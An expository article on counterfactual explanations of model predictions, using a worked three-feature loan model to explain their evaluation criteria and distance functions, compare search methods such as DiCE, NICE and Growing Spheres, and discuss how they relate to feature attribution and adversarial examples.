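# Counterfactual explanations of model predictions: how they are made, measured and judged

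## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation explains a computer model's prediction by describing a change to the input that would have led the same model to a different, specified prediction. For example, a customer might learn that a bank would have approved their loan if their income had been 11,000 higher. Counterfactual explanations belong to explainable AI, the field that aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a particularly influential class of methods in this field.

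Here, a model is any procedure that takes a description of a case and returns an answer. The items in the description, such as income or age, are features, and the answer is the prediction. The original input is the actual case that someone wants explained. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one answer to another. A counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual, describes a change to the original input that moves it to or across that boundary.

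### A loan model with three features

Suppose a bank scores its applicants on three features, with income and debt in thousands:

score = 0.10 × income − 0.20 × debt + 0.30 × years in job − 2.0

The bank approves the loan if the score is at least 0. One applicant has an income of 30, debt of 12 and one year in the job, so the score is 3.0 − 2.4 + 0.3 − 2.0 = −1.1 and the bank refuses the loan.

The score has to rise by 1.1. Each extra thousand of income adds 0.10, so an income 11 thousand higher would be enough. Each thousand off the debt adds 0.20, so cutting the debt by 5.5 thousand would also be enough. Each extra year in the job adds 0.30, so another 3.67 years would work too. These are three counterfactuals for the same refusal, and they can be combined in endless ways. For example, 5 thousand more income and 3 thousand less debt also add up to 1.1. The decision boundary here is a flat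 plane in the space of income, debt and years, and each of these answers is a different point on it. These points can be found with simple arithmetic, but a large neural network allows no such shortcut, so a computer has to search for the changed input.

With so many answers available, researchers need ways to choose among them.

- **Validity** is whether the changed input really gets the desired prediction: an income of 41 does, while an income of 40 leaves the score at −0.1. For a method that produces counterfactuals, it is the share of cases in which the method succeeds, and *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses the word in both senses.
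- **Minimality** is the requirement that no smaller change would have altered the prediction, and it has no meaning until someone chooses a distance function, because 11 thousand in income and 3.67 years in a job share no unit.
- **Plausibility** is whether the changed input resembles cases that really occur. All three answers above pass easily, but an applicant with an income of 15, debt of 1 and no time in the job could reach a score of 0 through debt alone only with a debt of −2.5.
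- **Actionability** is whether the person could carry out the change: our applicant may be able to pay off 5.5 thousand, but can do nothing about years in the job except wait.

Proximity is the distance between the original input and the counterfactual under the chosen distance function. Sparsity is how few features the counterfactual changes, so the three single-feature answers are as sparse as possible and the mixture is less sparse. Recourse is a set of actions by which a person can obtain a better decision from the model. Stability is whether a counterfactual remains valid after small changes, such as retraining. If the bank retrained its model and the constant moved from −2.0 to −2.2, an applicant who had raised their income to exactly 41 would be refused again.

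Papers use different terms and criteria. *Fair Recourse for All* uses "minimality" for the number of changed features, which most papers call sparsity. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, require a counterfactual to be "irreducible", meaning that no part of the change would have been enough by itself. The combination of 5 thousand more income and 3 thousand less debt is irreducible because either change alone leaves the score below 0, but it changes more features than necessary.

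### How it differs from feature attribution

The main alternative to a counterfactual explanation is feature attribution, which divides the credit or blame for a prediction among the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known version, SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from game theory. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the Shapley value using a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average rise in profit when that employee joins those already at work, across all the orders in which the staff might arrive. In SHAP, the features are the employees and the prediction is the profit. An absent feature takes values typical of the data instead of the applicant's own.

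In Lundberg and Lee's formula for a linear model with independent features, a feature's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the bank's average applicant has an income of 40, debt of 10 and five years in the job, which gives a score of 1.5.

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Attribution | Change that alone brings approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
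| Income | 30 | 40 | −1.0 | +11 |
| Debt | 12 | 10 | −0.4 | −5.5 |
| Years in job | 1 | 5 | −1.2 | +3.67 |

The attributions sum to −2.6, the gap between the average score of 1.5 and the applicant's −1.1. They show that a short time in the job counted most and debt least. They don't show what change would bring approval, and guessing one from them is risky. If the applicant raised their income to the average, its attribution would fall to zero, but they would still miss approval by 0.1. The attributions also depend on who else applies. At a bank whose average applicant owed 12 thousand, debt would have an attribution of zero, but cutting it by 5.5 thousand would still win the loan.

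Fernández-Loría and colleagues illustrate this with small constructed examples. In one, three yes-or-no features A, B and C all equal 1, and the system acts if the score, A + B + 10AC + 10BC, is at least 1. The score is 22. Feature C raises the score by 0 if it is added first, 10 if second and 20 if last, so its Shapley value is 10, against 6 each for A and B. But C makes no difference to the decision, because setting it to zero leaves a score of 2, still above the threshold. The only counterfactual is to set both A and B to zero.

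SHAP can divide up the decision itself instead of the score, but the attributions still don't show which changes would reverse the decision. For the first system, this gives A and B 0.5 each and C nothing, which is an improvement. A second system, which acts only if A and B are both present, gets the same three numbers. To reverse the decision, a person would have to change both features in the first system but only one of them, either A or B, in the second.

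Attribution has a different purpose. Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that importance weights were not designed to explain decisions, and Chen and colleagues recommend one form of Shapley value for debugging because it can identify which of several correlated features a model uses. An attribution also covers every feature at once, whereas the counterfactual "11 thousand more in income" doesn't show that time in the job matters.

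### Where the idea comes from

Philosophers use "counterfactual" for conditionals about hypothetical possibilities, such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". In the most popular analysis, which David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed around 1970, this sentence is true if the match lights in all the closest possible worlds in which I strike it. Lewis measured closeness by similarity to the actual world.

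The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes two difficulties that are also relevant to models. The first, from Nelson Goodman, is that the sentence about the match assumes that there is oxygen in the room, that the match is dry and so on, and it is hard to specify all these facts without circularity. The second is that what counts as similar depends on context. Whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults had he been in charge during the Korean War depends on whether the conversation is about his brutality or his weapons. With a model, the first difficulty mostly disappears, because every feature the explanation leaves out is stipulated to keep its value, but the second remains in the choice of distance function.

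In a separate line of philosophy, on contrastive explanation, Peter Lipton observed that people who ask why something happened often mean "why this rather than that?" The right answer depends on the "that", which Lipton calls the foil. *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. In a counterfactual explanation, the foil is the desired prediction, which for our applicant is approval.

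Lipton also describes an ideal experiment, in which people would compare a case with itself in a nearby possible world where the effect did not occur. Since they cannot do this, they use a similar case in the actual world instead. Anyone who can query a model can perform the ideal experiment on it by changing the input, running the model again and looking at the output. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give this as the reason the causes of a computer system's decisions are easier to understand than those of natural phenomena.

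Fernández-Loría and colleagues credit David Martens and Foster Provost with first applying the idea to a system's decisions, in 2014. Martens and Provost explained why a classifier had put a document in a given category by finding a set of words whose removal would change the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made counterfactuals prominent with *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), written during a dispute over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Companies had reasons to keep their models private, including trade secrets and the fear that applicants would game the system. Disclosure might not have helped much anyway, since even the small network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades from three features had 941 weights.

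Wachter and colleagues proposed describing how a model's output depends on the facts of the case, without explaining the model's internal workings. In their opening example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned another specified score if those variables had had other specified values and everything else had stayed constant. Ideally, the new values differ as little as possible from the old, giving the "closest possible world". But they thought several varied counterfactuals would often be more helpful than the single closest one, which might involve something the person cannot change.

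### Changes to an input and changes in the world

In a counterfactual explanation, the word "counterfactual" refers only to what the model would have returned for a different input. This can mislead readers, because in everyday speech and much of statistics the word refers to what would have happened in the world.

Wachter and colleagues start from statements about a believer, of the form "if q were false, S would not believe p". Someone might trust a person because that person is a Capricorn. Being a Capricorn then explains the trust, whether or not Capricorns are trustworthy. Similarly, the loan model's result of 11 thousand is a fact about the bank's formula, and is no evidence that a higher income makes people repay their loans.

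A person who sets out to earn 11 thousand more may not end up with the changed input either. Chen and colleagues, writing about attributions, distinguish changing a feature's value in the computer from changing the thing in the world that the feature represents. If our applicant gets the higher income by moving to a new employer, years in the job falls from 1 to 0. The score becomes 4.1 − 2.4 + 0 − 2.0 = −0.3, and the bank refuses again.

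Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats features as independent and gave two reasons for accepting this. First, an accurate causal model of how features such as age and body weight affect one another is very hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience. Second, one use of a counterfactual is to help people find mistakes in their records, which doesn't require a causal model. If a clerk typed an applicant's income as 30 instead of 41, correcting that entry changes nothing else. This defence works for finding mistakes but is weaker for advice about what to do next, as the example of the applicant with the new employer shows.

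### End users and auditors

Wachter and colleagues originally proposed counterfactual explanations to help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it, and see what would have to change for a better result in future. In the loan case, this person, the end user, usually wants to know how to get approved. An auditor checks a model for faults or discrimination on behalf of others, often without access to its internals, and wants to know how the model behaves across many applicants.

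*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) concludes from a theoretical analysis that counterfactual explanations are "extremely helpful for auditing". Wachter and colleagues expected large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that outsiders who distrust a company may need an impractically large number of queries to check that its explanations are not made up.

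## Finding the smallest change that alters a prediction

A search for a counterfactual has four steps, whatever the model:

1. State the target prediction. For the loan model, this is a score of at least 0. For a model that outputs a number, such as a house price, it can be a range of acceptable values, as Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) propose in *counterfactuals: An R Package for Counterfactual Explanation Methods*.
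2. Choose a distance function, so that "smallest" has a meaning.
3. Search for the closest input that meets the target.
4. Run the model on the result. Many methods search with an approximation of the model or of the input, and rounding can spoil a correct answer. If the bank tells our applicant to stay in the job another three and a half years instead of 3.67, the score will reach only −0.05 and the bank will refuse the loan again.

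Most of the research concerns the search. The choice of distance takes no computing power, but it can change the answer completely.

### How the distance decides the explanation

The simplest distance function, L1 or Manhattan distance, adds up the sizes of the changes to all features. The three single-feature counterfactuals for our applicant have L1 distances of 11 (income), 5.5 (debt) and 3.67 (years in the job), so the closest is the one with 3.67 more years in the job. But the result depends on the units. If the bank counted time in the job in months, the same change would have a distance of 44, and the closest counterfactual would be 5.5 thousand less debt.

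Wachter and colleagues remove the units by dividing each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median gap between people's values and the median value, so it reflects how much applicants typically differ. Suppose the MAD is 10 for income, 4 for debt and 2 for years in the job. The distances become 1.10 for income, 1.375 for debt and 1.83 for years, and the closest counterfactual is now the one that raises income by 11 thousand.

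L2 distance, also called Euclidean or straight-line distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Minimizing it instead changes all three features.

| Distance function | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | no change | no change | +3.67 |
| L1 divided by MAD | +11 | no change | no change |
| L2 | +0.79 | −1.57 | +2.36 |
| L2 divided by MAD | +5.5 | −1.76 | +0.66 |

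Under L1, each further unit of change in a feature adds the same amount to the distance, so the smallest change that alters the prediction changes only the feature that raises the score most per unit of distance. That feature is income, which raises the score by 1.0 per MAD unit, compared with 0.8 for debt and 0.6 for years. Under L2, a small first step in an unchanged feature adds almost nothing to the distance, so the smallest change is spread across features.

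Wachter and colleagues saw the same effect in their small network that predicted law students' grades. For a student with a grade average of 3.7, an entrance exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction, they asked what would have made the prediction exactly average. Unscaled squared L2 distance gave an exam score of 45.9 and an impossible grade average of −1.6. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so a drop of more than five points counted as a small change. Scaling by standard deviation gave a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. L1 with MAD left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

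L1 with MAD is a sensible default for explanations that people have to read, but it fails for features that rarely vary. If more than half of a bank's applicants have never missed a payment, the MAD of missed payments is 0 and the distance is undefined. L2 fits better when the features share a unit and many small changes at once are plausible, as with readings from a set of similar sensors.

### Sparsity and mixed data

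Sparsity can also serve as a distance function. L0 distance is the number of features changed, regardless of how far each one moves. All three single-feature answers for our applicant have an L0 distance of 1, so L0 can't be used to choose between them. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021) make the same criticism in *NICE*, that L0 treats a raise of $200 and a raise of $10,000 as equal.

Counting the changed features is meant to keep explanations short and easy to read. Brughmans and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can process five to nine pieces of information at once, but also studies in which users preferred more complex explanations. L0 is therefore most useful as a cap or a tie-breaker alongside another distance, especially for models with dozens or hundreds of features. Changing fewer features can also mean changing one of them by more. Our applicant needs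 11 thousand more income if nothing else changes, but only 5.5 thousand more if debt and years in the job each change a little as well.

L0 is also hard to minimise. It jumps from 0 to 1 at the slightest change to a feature, so it can't guide a search that works by small improvements. Many methods therefore minimise L1, which also tends to leave features unchanged, or find a counterfactual first and then undo unnecessary changes.

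Most application forms mix numbers with categories, such as type of housing, and Gower distance handles both. For a number, it divides the size of the change by that feature's range in the data. For a category, it counts 0 if the value stays the same and 1 if it changes. It then averages these values over all the features.

Suppose incomes at our bank span 100 thousand and the form also records whether the applicant has a guarantor. Before averaging, an income increase of 11 thousand counts as 0.11, while finding a guarantor counts as 1, as much as a raise of 100 thousand. That may greatly overstate the difficulty for someone with a willing parent. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, use the same rule for categories because measuring how common each value is doesn't reflect difficulty either. A degree is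 hard to obtain however many people have one. They let users set their own weights. Gower distance is also sensitive to extreme values. A single applicant with an income of 1,000 thousand would make every income change count roughly a tenth as much, but would hardly affect the MAD.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, measure changes in population percentiles instead. One of their cost functions is the largest percentile shift in any feature, so a minimum cost of 0.25 means that a person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more to get the desired prediction. Another gives more weight to changes at high percentiles. Under it, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income has between six and seven times the cost of moving from the 50th to the 55th, because it halves the share of people with higher incomes.

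Under any of these distances, finding a counterfactual proves only that a change of that size is enough to alter the prediction. Few methods can prove that no smaller change would work, because they would have to rule out every input closer to the original.

### Following the gradient

Wachter and colleagues turned the search into a problem that ordinary machine-learning software could already solve. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce an error while the data stay fixed. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the input, so as to minimise

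λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ the candidate counterfactual, f(x′) the model's prediction for it, y′ the target and d the distance function. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from the original. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second.

The search starts from a random input. At each step, the software computes the gradient, which measures how the total responds to a small change in each feature, and changes the features to lower the total. When the total stops falling, the software checks the prediction. If the prediction is still too far from the target, the software raises λ and searches again.

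The loan model shows why λ has to rise. With L1 distance divided by MAD and a target score of 0, the best answer at λ = 1 raises income by 6 thousand and leaves the score at −0.5. At λ = 10 the increase is 10.5 thousand and the score is −0.05, and at λ = 100 they are 10.95 thousand and −0.005. The score never reaches 0 because, very close to the target, a further increase in income adds more to the distance term than it takes off the squared penalty. One remedy is to set the target slightly past the boundary. With a target of 0.1, λ = 10 gives an increase of 11.5 thousand and a score of 0.05, so the bank approves the loan.

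Many programs still keep λ fixed. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (Kinjo, 2026) gives three reasons: the strict version of the problem is often hard to solve, it may have no solution, and a fixed λ can naturally be read as the trade-off between reaching the goal and keeping the change feasible. But with a fixed λ, some answers don't change the decision, as at λ = 1 above, so the final check matters even more.

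This method needs access to the gradients of a model that has usable ones, such as a neural network. Tree-based models, which are often the most accurate on tabular data, lack usable gradients because their output changes in jumps. Software can estimate a gradient by trying many small changes, but this is slow. In the first version of *NICE*, Brughmans and Martens (2021) ran CFproto, which minimises a similar objective, without access to gradients. It took more than three minutes on average to explain one prediction of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

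Gradient search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change, or any valid answer. It can stop at a local minimum, a point that is better than those around it but worse than one further away. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The search can also give categorical features impossible values. In the law school data, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. The researchers therefore ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, then kept the answer closer to the original input. The same approach would take 1,024 runs for ten yes-or-no features.

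### Several answers at once: DiCE

An applicant who can't earn 11 thousand more needs another option. The different end points of repeated gradient searches can serve as alternatives, but they often turn out to be near-copies of one another. Mothilal and colleagues built DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) to search for several counterfactuals together. It minimises

average prediction loss + λ₁ × average distance from the original − λ₂ × diversity

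DiCE measures diversity as the determinant of a table that holds the similarity of every pair of counterfactuals, where similarity is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). For two counterfactuals, this is 1 minus the square of their similarity. If distance is the average, over the three features, of the difference divided by MAD, then "11 thousand more income" and "12 thousand more income" are 0.033 apart and have a diversity of only 0.06. "11 thousand more income" and "5.5 thousand less debt" are 0.825 apart and have a diversity of 0.70. DiCE subtracts λ₂ times the diversity from the loss it minimizes, so this term favors the second pair.

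DiCE also changes the prediction loss. Many models output a probability, with approval at 0.5, so a loss that pulls the probability to 1 would lead to needlessly large changes. DiCE uses a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the model's raw score, before conversion to a probability, reaches 1 (a probability of about 0.73). The search can still overshoot. If our loan score were the raw score, the loss would reach zero only when income had risen by 21 thousand, though the distance term might stop the search sooner.

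DiCE searches by gradient descent from random starting points, for at most 5,000 steps. It represents each categorical feature as a set of numbers between 0 and 1, one per category, and picks the category with the largest number at the end. It then makes the counterfactuals sparser by restoring numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, one at a time, as long as the new prediction holds.

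In Mothilal and colleagues' experiments, DiCE's counterfactuals were more diverse than those of simpler methods but lay further from the original input. Nearly all of them were valid on the four datasets, which covered income, bail and two kinds of credit decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports validity of 96% or more on three datasets with DiCE's default settings, but as low as 68% on hospital triage data.

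The original method requires gradients, although in their comparison Brughmans and colleagues ran DiCE without access to the model's internals. The original method is still a common starting point, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds on its definition.

### Exact answers for linear models

For a linear model like the bank's, an optimisation solver can find the smallest change and prove that no smaller one works. Ustun and colleagues first list the allowed changes to each feature and assign each change a size. An integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number choices, then selects at most one change per feature so that the changes together raise the score enough and their total size is as small as possible. Standard solvers can rule out whole groups of combinations without trying each one, and they return either the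 smallest combination that works or a proof that none does. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second.

Proving that no counterfactual exists can be as useful as finding one. Suppose our applicant could earn at most 2 thousand more and pay off at most 3 thousand this year. Those changes add at most 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 to the score, so no counterfactual exists within these limits. Addition is enough to show this here, but real limits interact. For example, a rule might allow only one of several linked features to change, which would require a solver. If a gradient search finds no counterfactual, either none exists or the search missed it. Ustun and colleagues consider this difference essential for knowing whether a model leaves people a way to get a better decision.

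The same program can list alternatives by excluding the combination of features in each answer and solving the problem again. Ustun and colleagues call this list a flipset. In one credit model, a person whose most recent payment was $0 could be approved by paying $790. A payment of $515 would be enough if the person had two months with a zero balance in the last half-year instead of one, and with four such months no payment would be needed.

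The guarantee covers only the listed changes. If the list lets income rise in steps of 5 thousand, the program will return an increase of 15 thousand for our applicant instead of 11 thousand. The method also requires a linear model whose weights are known. Ustun and colleagues suggest approximating a non-linear model with a linear one near the original input, but acknowledge that the method can then no longer prove that no answer exists.

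Logic solvers can extend the guarantee to some non-linear models. MACE, by Karimi and colleagues, translates the model into logical formulas and always finds a counterfactual, but Brughmans and colleagues note that the solver slows it down. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) write in *Recourse Bench* that the computation these methods need often grows exponentially on large datasets or deep networks.

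### Searching with only the decisions

Someone outside the bank may be able to see only whether the model approves or refuses each application. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues designed an algorithm for this situation, called Growing Spheres, in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017). It doesn't need gradients, scores or any data beyond the original input.

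The algorithm first generates random inputs inside a small ball around the original (10,000 in the news experiment described below). If any of them gets the other prediction, a closer one may exist, so the algorithm halves the radius and repeats until none does. It then samples thin shells further and further out until an input gets the other prediction, and keeps the closest such input. Finally, it reduces the number of changed features by resetting them to their original values one at a time, smallest change first, until the prediction flips back. The explanation is the last version that kept the new prediction.

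On the loan model, in its original units, the first approved input would lie near the L2 answer: 0.79 thousand more income, 1.57 thousand less debt and 2.36 more years. The sparsity step would not remove any of these changes, because the score has barely reached 0 and undoing even the income change would lower it by 0.08. The step works better when the model ignores some features or responds in jumps. Laugel and colleagues applied the algorithm to a random forest that used 58 features to predict whether articles on the website Mashable would be shared more than 1,400 times. For one article, the explanation changed only two features.

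Growing Spheres finds the closest input among those it samples, which may not be the closest that exists. The space it can miss grows with the number of features. It handles only numerical features, and its answers may be unrealistic. Laugel and colleagues accept unrealistic answers because they want to learn about the classifier, whether or not its predictions are correct.

A more practical problem is the number of queries, since a model's owner may limit them or charge for each one. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) reduces the number by fitting a surrogate, a statistical stand-in for the model, to the yes-or-no answers collected so far. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which estimates the probability of approval at any input and how uncertain that estimate is. ACE next queries the model at the input with the largest expected improvement over the best counterfactual so far. It scores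 candidates by their distance plus λ times the gap between the estimated probability and 0.5, with extra penalties for unrealistic inputs and for changing many features. It raises λ during the search, much as Wachter and colleagues do. For categories, it divides the possible values into smaller and smaller groups and searches within them.

The surrogate may put the decision boundary in the wrong place. One more query to the model is enough to check whether the counterfactual is valid, but not whether a closer one exists in a region that ACE never explored.

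When the model also outputs scores, genetic algorithms are another option. MOC, one of three methods in the software by Dandl and colleagues, keeps a population of candidates, combines and randomly alters them, and favours the better ones over many generations. It treats validity, distance, sparsity and plausibility as separate goals, so users don't have to weight them in advance. It returns every candidate except those for which another candidate is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The results can include candidates that stay close to the original but miss the target prediction, so MOC lets users penalise such candidates.

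### Starting from a real case

A bank can find counterfactuals in its records of past applicants, since every approved applicant is an input that gets the desired prediction. Google's interactive What-If Tool returns the most similar existing case with a different prediction. Such a case is realistic by definition, but it usually differs from the original input more than necessary, and it may expose another customer's record.

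NICE (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations), a method by Brughmans and colleagues, starts from such a case and moves back towards the original. It first finds the most similar case that has the other outcome and that the model classified correctly. For our applicant, this is someone whom the bank would approve and who repaid. Suppose this person has an income of 37, debt of 8 and four years in the job, which gives a score of 1.3.

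NICE then copies one value at a time from this neighbour into our applicant's record. Copying the income gives a score of −0.4, the debt −0.3 and the years in the job −0.2. None of these is enough for approval, so the version of NICE that aims for sparsity keeps the change with the highest score, the four years, and tries a second value. Also copying the debt gives 0.6, while also copying the income gives 0.5, so NICE keeps the debt. The model now approves the applicant, and the search ends with a debt of 8 and four years in the job.

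Of the other versions, one chooses the value to copy by the gain in score per unit of distance, and another favours values that keep the record similar to the training data. All of them always return a valid counterfactual if the data contain at least one correctly classified case with the other outcome, because in the worst case NICE copies every value and ends up with the neighbour. SEDC, an older method, has no such guarantee. It copies each feature's average or most common value, and a record made up of these values may get the same prediction as the original. In the first version of *NICE*, Brughmans and Martens found that SEDC produced an explanation for only 69% of random forest predictions and 76% of neural network predictions.

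But NICE doesn't guarantee the smallest change, even for a model as simple as ours. With four years in the job, a debt of 11 would have been enough, but NICE copied the neighbour's debt of 8. It also couldn't have raised income by 11 thousand, because the neighbour earns only 7 thousand more. NICE works with any classifier that outputs scores, but it needs the training data, which customers of an outside prediction service usually don't have. FACE, a related method, moves towards real cases along paths through regions where the data is dense.

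### Searching in a compressed space

For images, the smallest change is often too faint for people to notice, which makes it useless as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues point out that finding it is the same task as making an adversarial perturbation, an imperceptible change that makes a classifier assign the wrong label. Generative methods avoid this problem by considering only inputs that a second model, trained on real data, can produce.

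The second model is often an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, called its code, and a decoder turns codes back into inputs. The search then changes the code instead of the pixels or features. REVISE, by Joshi and colleagues, minimises the same kind of objective as Wachter and colleagues, but the candidate x′ is now the decoder's output. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) writes this search and the ordinary one as a single formula, which gives the ordinary search when the decoder is replaced by a function that leaves its input unchanged. Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-CF*, start from the original's code and follow the gradient until the classifier gives the desired probability. *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (2022) describes another method, much like Growing Spheres, that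 samples codes from a ball around the original's code and enlarges the ball until one of them decodes to an input with the desired prediction.

For images, *CF-OPT* (2024) suggests measuring the distance between codes, because adding up pixel differences is a poor measure of how similar two images look. However, the "smallest" change is then smallest on a scale that people can't interpret.

These methods don't guarantee a realistic answer, let alone the closest one. *Clarity* (2022) found that REVISE's images were generally better and less noisy than those made by searching over pixels, but some were still unrealistic. The results depend on how well the autoencoder has learned the data, and Ahmed and colleagues add that decoders have trouble reproducing categories accurately.

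Decoding is also inexact, which makes the counterfactual less sparse. If the decoder reconstructed our applicant with an income of 31, debt of 11.6 and 1.2 years in the job, all three features would have changed and the score would have risen from −1.1 to −0.86 before the search began.

### Training a model to produce counterfactuals

The methods described so far run a new search for each person. A newer approach trains a model once and then uses it to produce counterfactuals for anyone. In *CounteRGAN*, Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2020) trained a generator network against both the classifier and a second network that learns to tell real data from generated data. They reported speed-ups of 50 to more than 90,000 times over existing methods.

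*CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that builds each counterfactual in steps. At each step, the model either chooses a feature to change and then its new value, or stops. The reward for a finished counterfactual is the product of its scores for validity, distance, plausibility and sparsity. The sparsity score is 1 for one changed feature, 0.37 for two and 0.14 for three. After successful training, the model produces each counterfactual with a probability proportional to its reward, so one with twice the reward appears twice as often. Repeated sampling therefore gives a varied set of good counterfactuals without a separate diversity term.

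The stepwise design makes it easy for the software to block changes to features an applicant can't change, without retraining. The design also handles numbers and categories in the same way by sorting numbers into bins, though this makes the answers coarser. With bins 5 thousand wide, for example, the model couldn't output an income increase of exactly 11 thousand.

Furman and colleagues' model can also produce counterfactuals that don't change the decision, so users have to filter them out. Its training reward gives partial credit for near misses, because an all-or-nothing reward would provide little guidance. A candidate with a 45% probability of approval and a 55% probability of refusal, for example, still earns a validity score of about 0.9.

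Kinjo also samples counterfactuals but doesn't train a generator. The method gives every possible input a probability that falls as the input gets further from the original and as its prediction gets further from the target, then draws samples from this distribution. Kinjo proves that the most probable input is the one that minimises the Wachter objective with a fixed λ.

This gives another way to interpret the choice of distance. L1 corresponds to a Laplace distribution of changes around the original, which is sharply peaked, and squared L2 corresponds to a normal distribution. It also shows that the closest counterfactual may be only slightly more probable than the alternatives, which someone who sees only that counterfactual wouldn't know. For our applicant, if we use L1 divided by MAD and assume that all three single-feature answers meet the target equally well, the income answer is only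 1.3 times as probable as the debt answer and 2.1 times as probable as the one about years in the job.

Kinjo's method works with any model whose loss a program can calculate. However, if the successful samples form two separate groups, their average can fall between the groups and fail to alter the prediction.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the type of model, the access to it and whether the user needs a guarantee.

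| Model and access | Method | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, weights known | Integer programming | Cheapest allowed change, or proof that none exists | Covers only the listed changes |
| Neural network, gradients available | Wachter objective | None | Local minima, meaningless category values |
| Same, several options wanted | DiCE | None | Larger changes |
| Same, with training data, especially images | Search over an autoencoder's codes | None | Depends on the autoencoder, poor sparsity |
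| Any classifier, scores and training data available | NICE | Always a valid answer | Often not the smallest change |
| Any classifier, decisions only, cheap queries | Growing Spheres | None | Thousands of queries, numerical features only |
| Any classifier, decisions only, costly queries | ACE | None with a limited number of queries | Errors in the surrogate |
| Any classifier, probabilities and training data available, many people to serve | CounterFlowNet | Respects blocked changes | Coarse values, some invalid answers |

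## Checking that the changed input is realistic

Most of the searches described so far consider only the model's prediction and the distance from the original input, so they can return an input that has never occurred. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) argues that such methods implicitly draw counterfactuals from a ball around the original input instead of from the data.

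Changing one feature alone can produce an unrealistic input, because features tend to move together. If the bank also recorded income tax, a search could raise our applicant's income by 11 thousand and leave the tax unchanged, a combination no real applicant would have. A model also gives an answer for every input, even where it had no training data. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) point out in *FACE* that classifiers tend to be less reliable where training data is sparse, especially near the decision boundary. An applicant who follows such a counterfactual may get the loan and then have a high risk of defaulting.

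### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that resembles real data but that a model gets wrong, usually because someone has changed it slightly to cause the error. In a well-known case, an image classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes a loan applicant who gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than they do.

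Attackers and explainers can use the same search method, on images and other data. DeepFool, a standard attack, moves the input straight towards the decision boundary. For a linear model, it changes each feature by that feature's weight multiplied by −(score) / (sum of squared weights). For our applicant, the multiplier is 1.1 / 0.14 = 7.86, and the attack returns the counterfactual that minimises L2 distance.

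Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, mathematically analysed the overlap between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. For models that are roughly linear near the original input, they derived limits on how far apart the two can be, and settings under which they coincide. They then compared how the methods ranked features by the size of the change. On census data about income, the average rank correlation between an explanation method and an attack was between 0.90 and 0.98 when both belonged to the same family, and between 0.63 and 0.86 when they didn't. One of the two families searches only among inputs that a generative model can produce. Attackers can therefore restrict their search to realistic inputs too, so this restriction doesn't separate explanations from attacks.

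Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same thing. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but thought that adversarial examples use less suitable distance functions and often describe impossible worlds. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider the two formally equivalent. They argue that a poorly chosen distance function still gives a possible explanation, and that some attacks work on physical objects, which are obviously possible. They think the difference is in what the features mean to people, who can understand "11 thousand more in income" but not a list of pixel changes.

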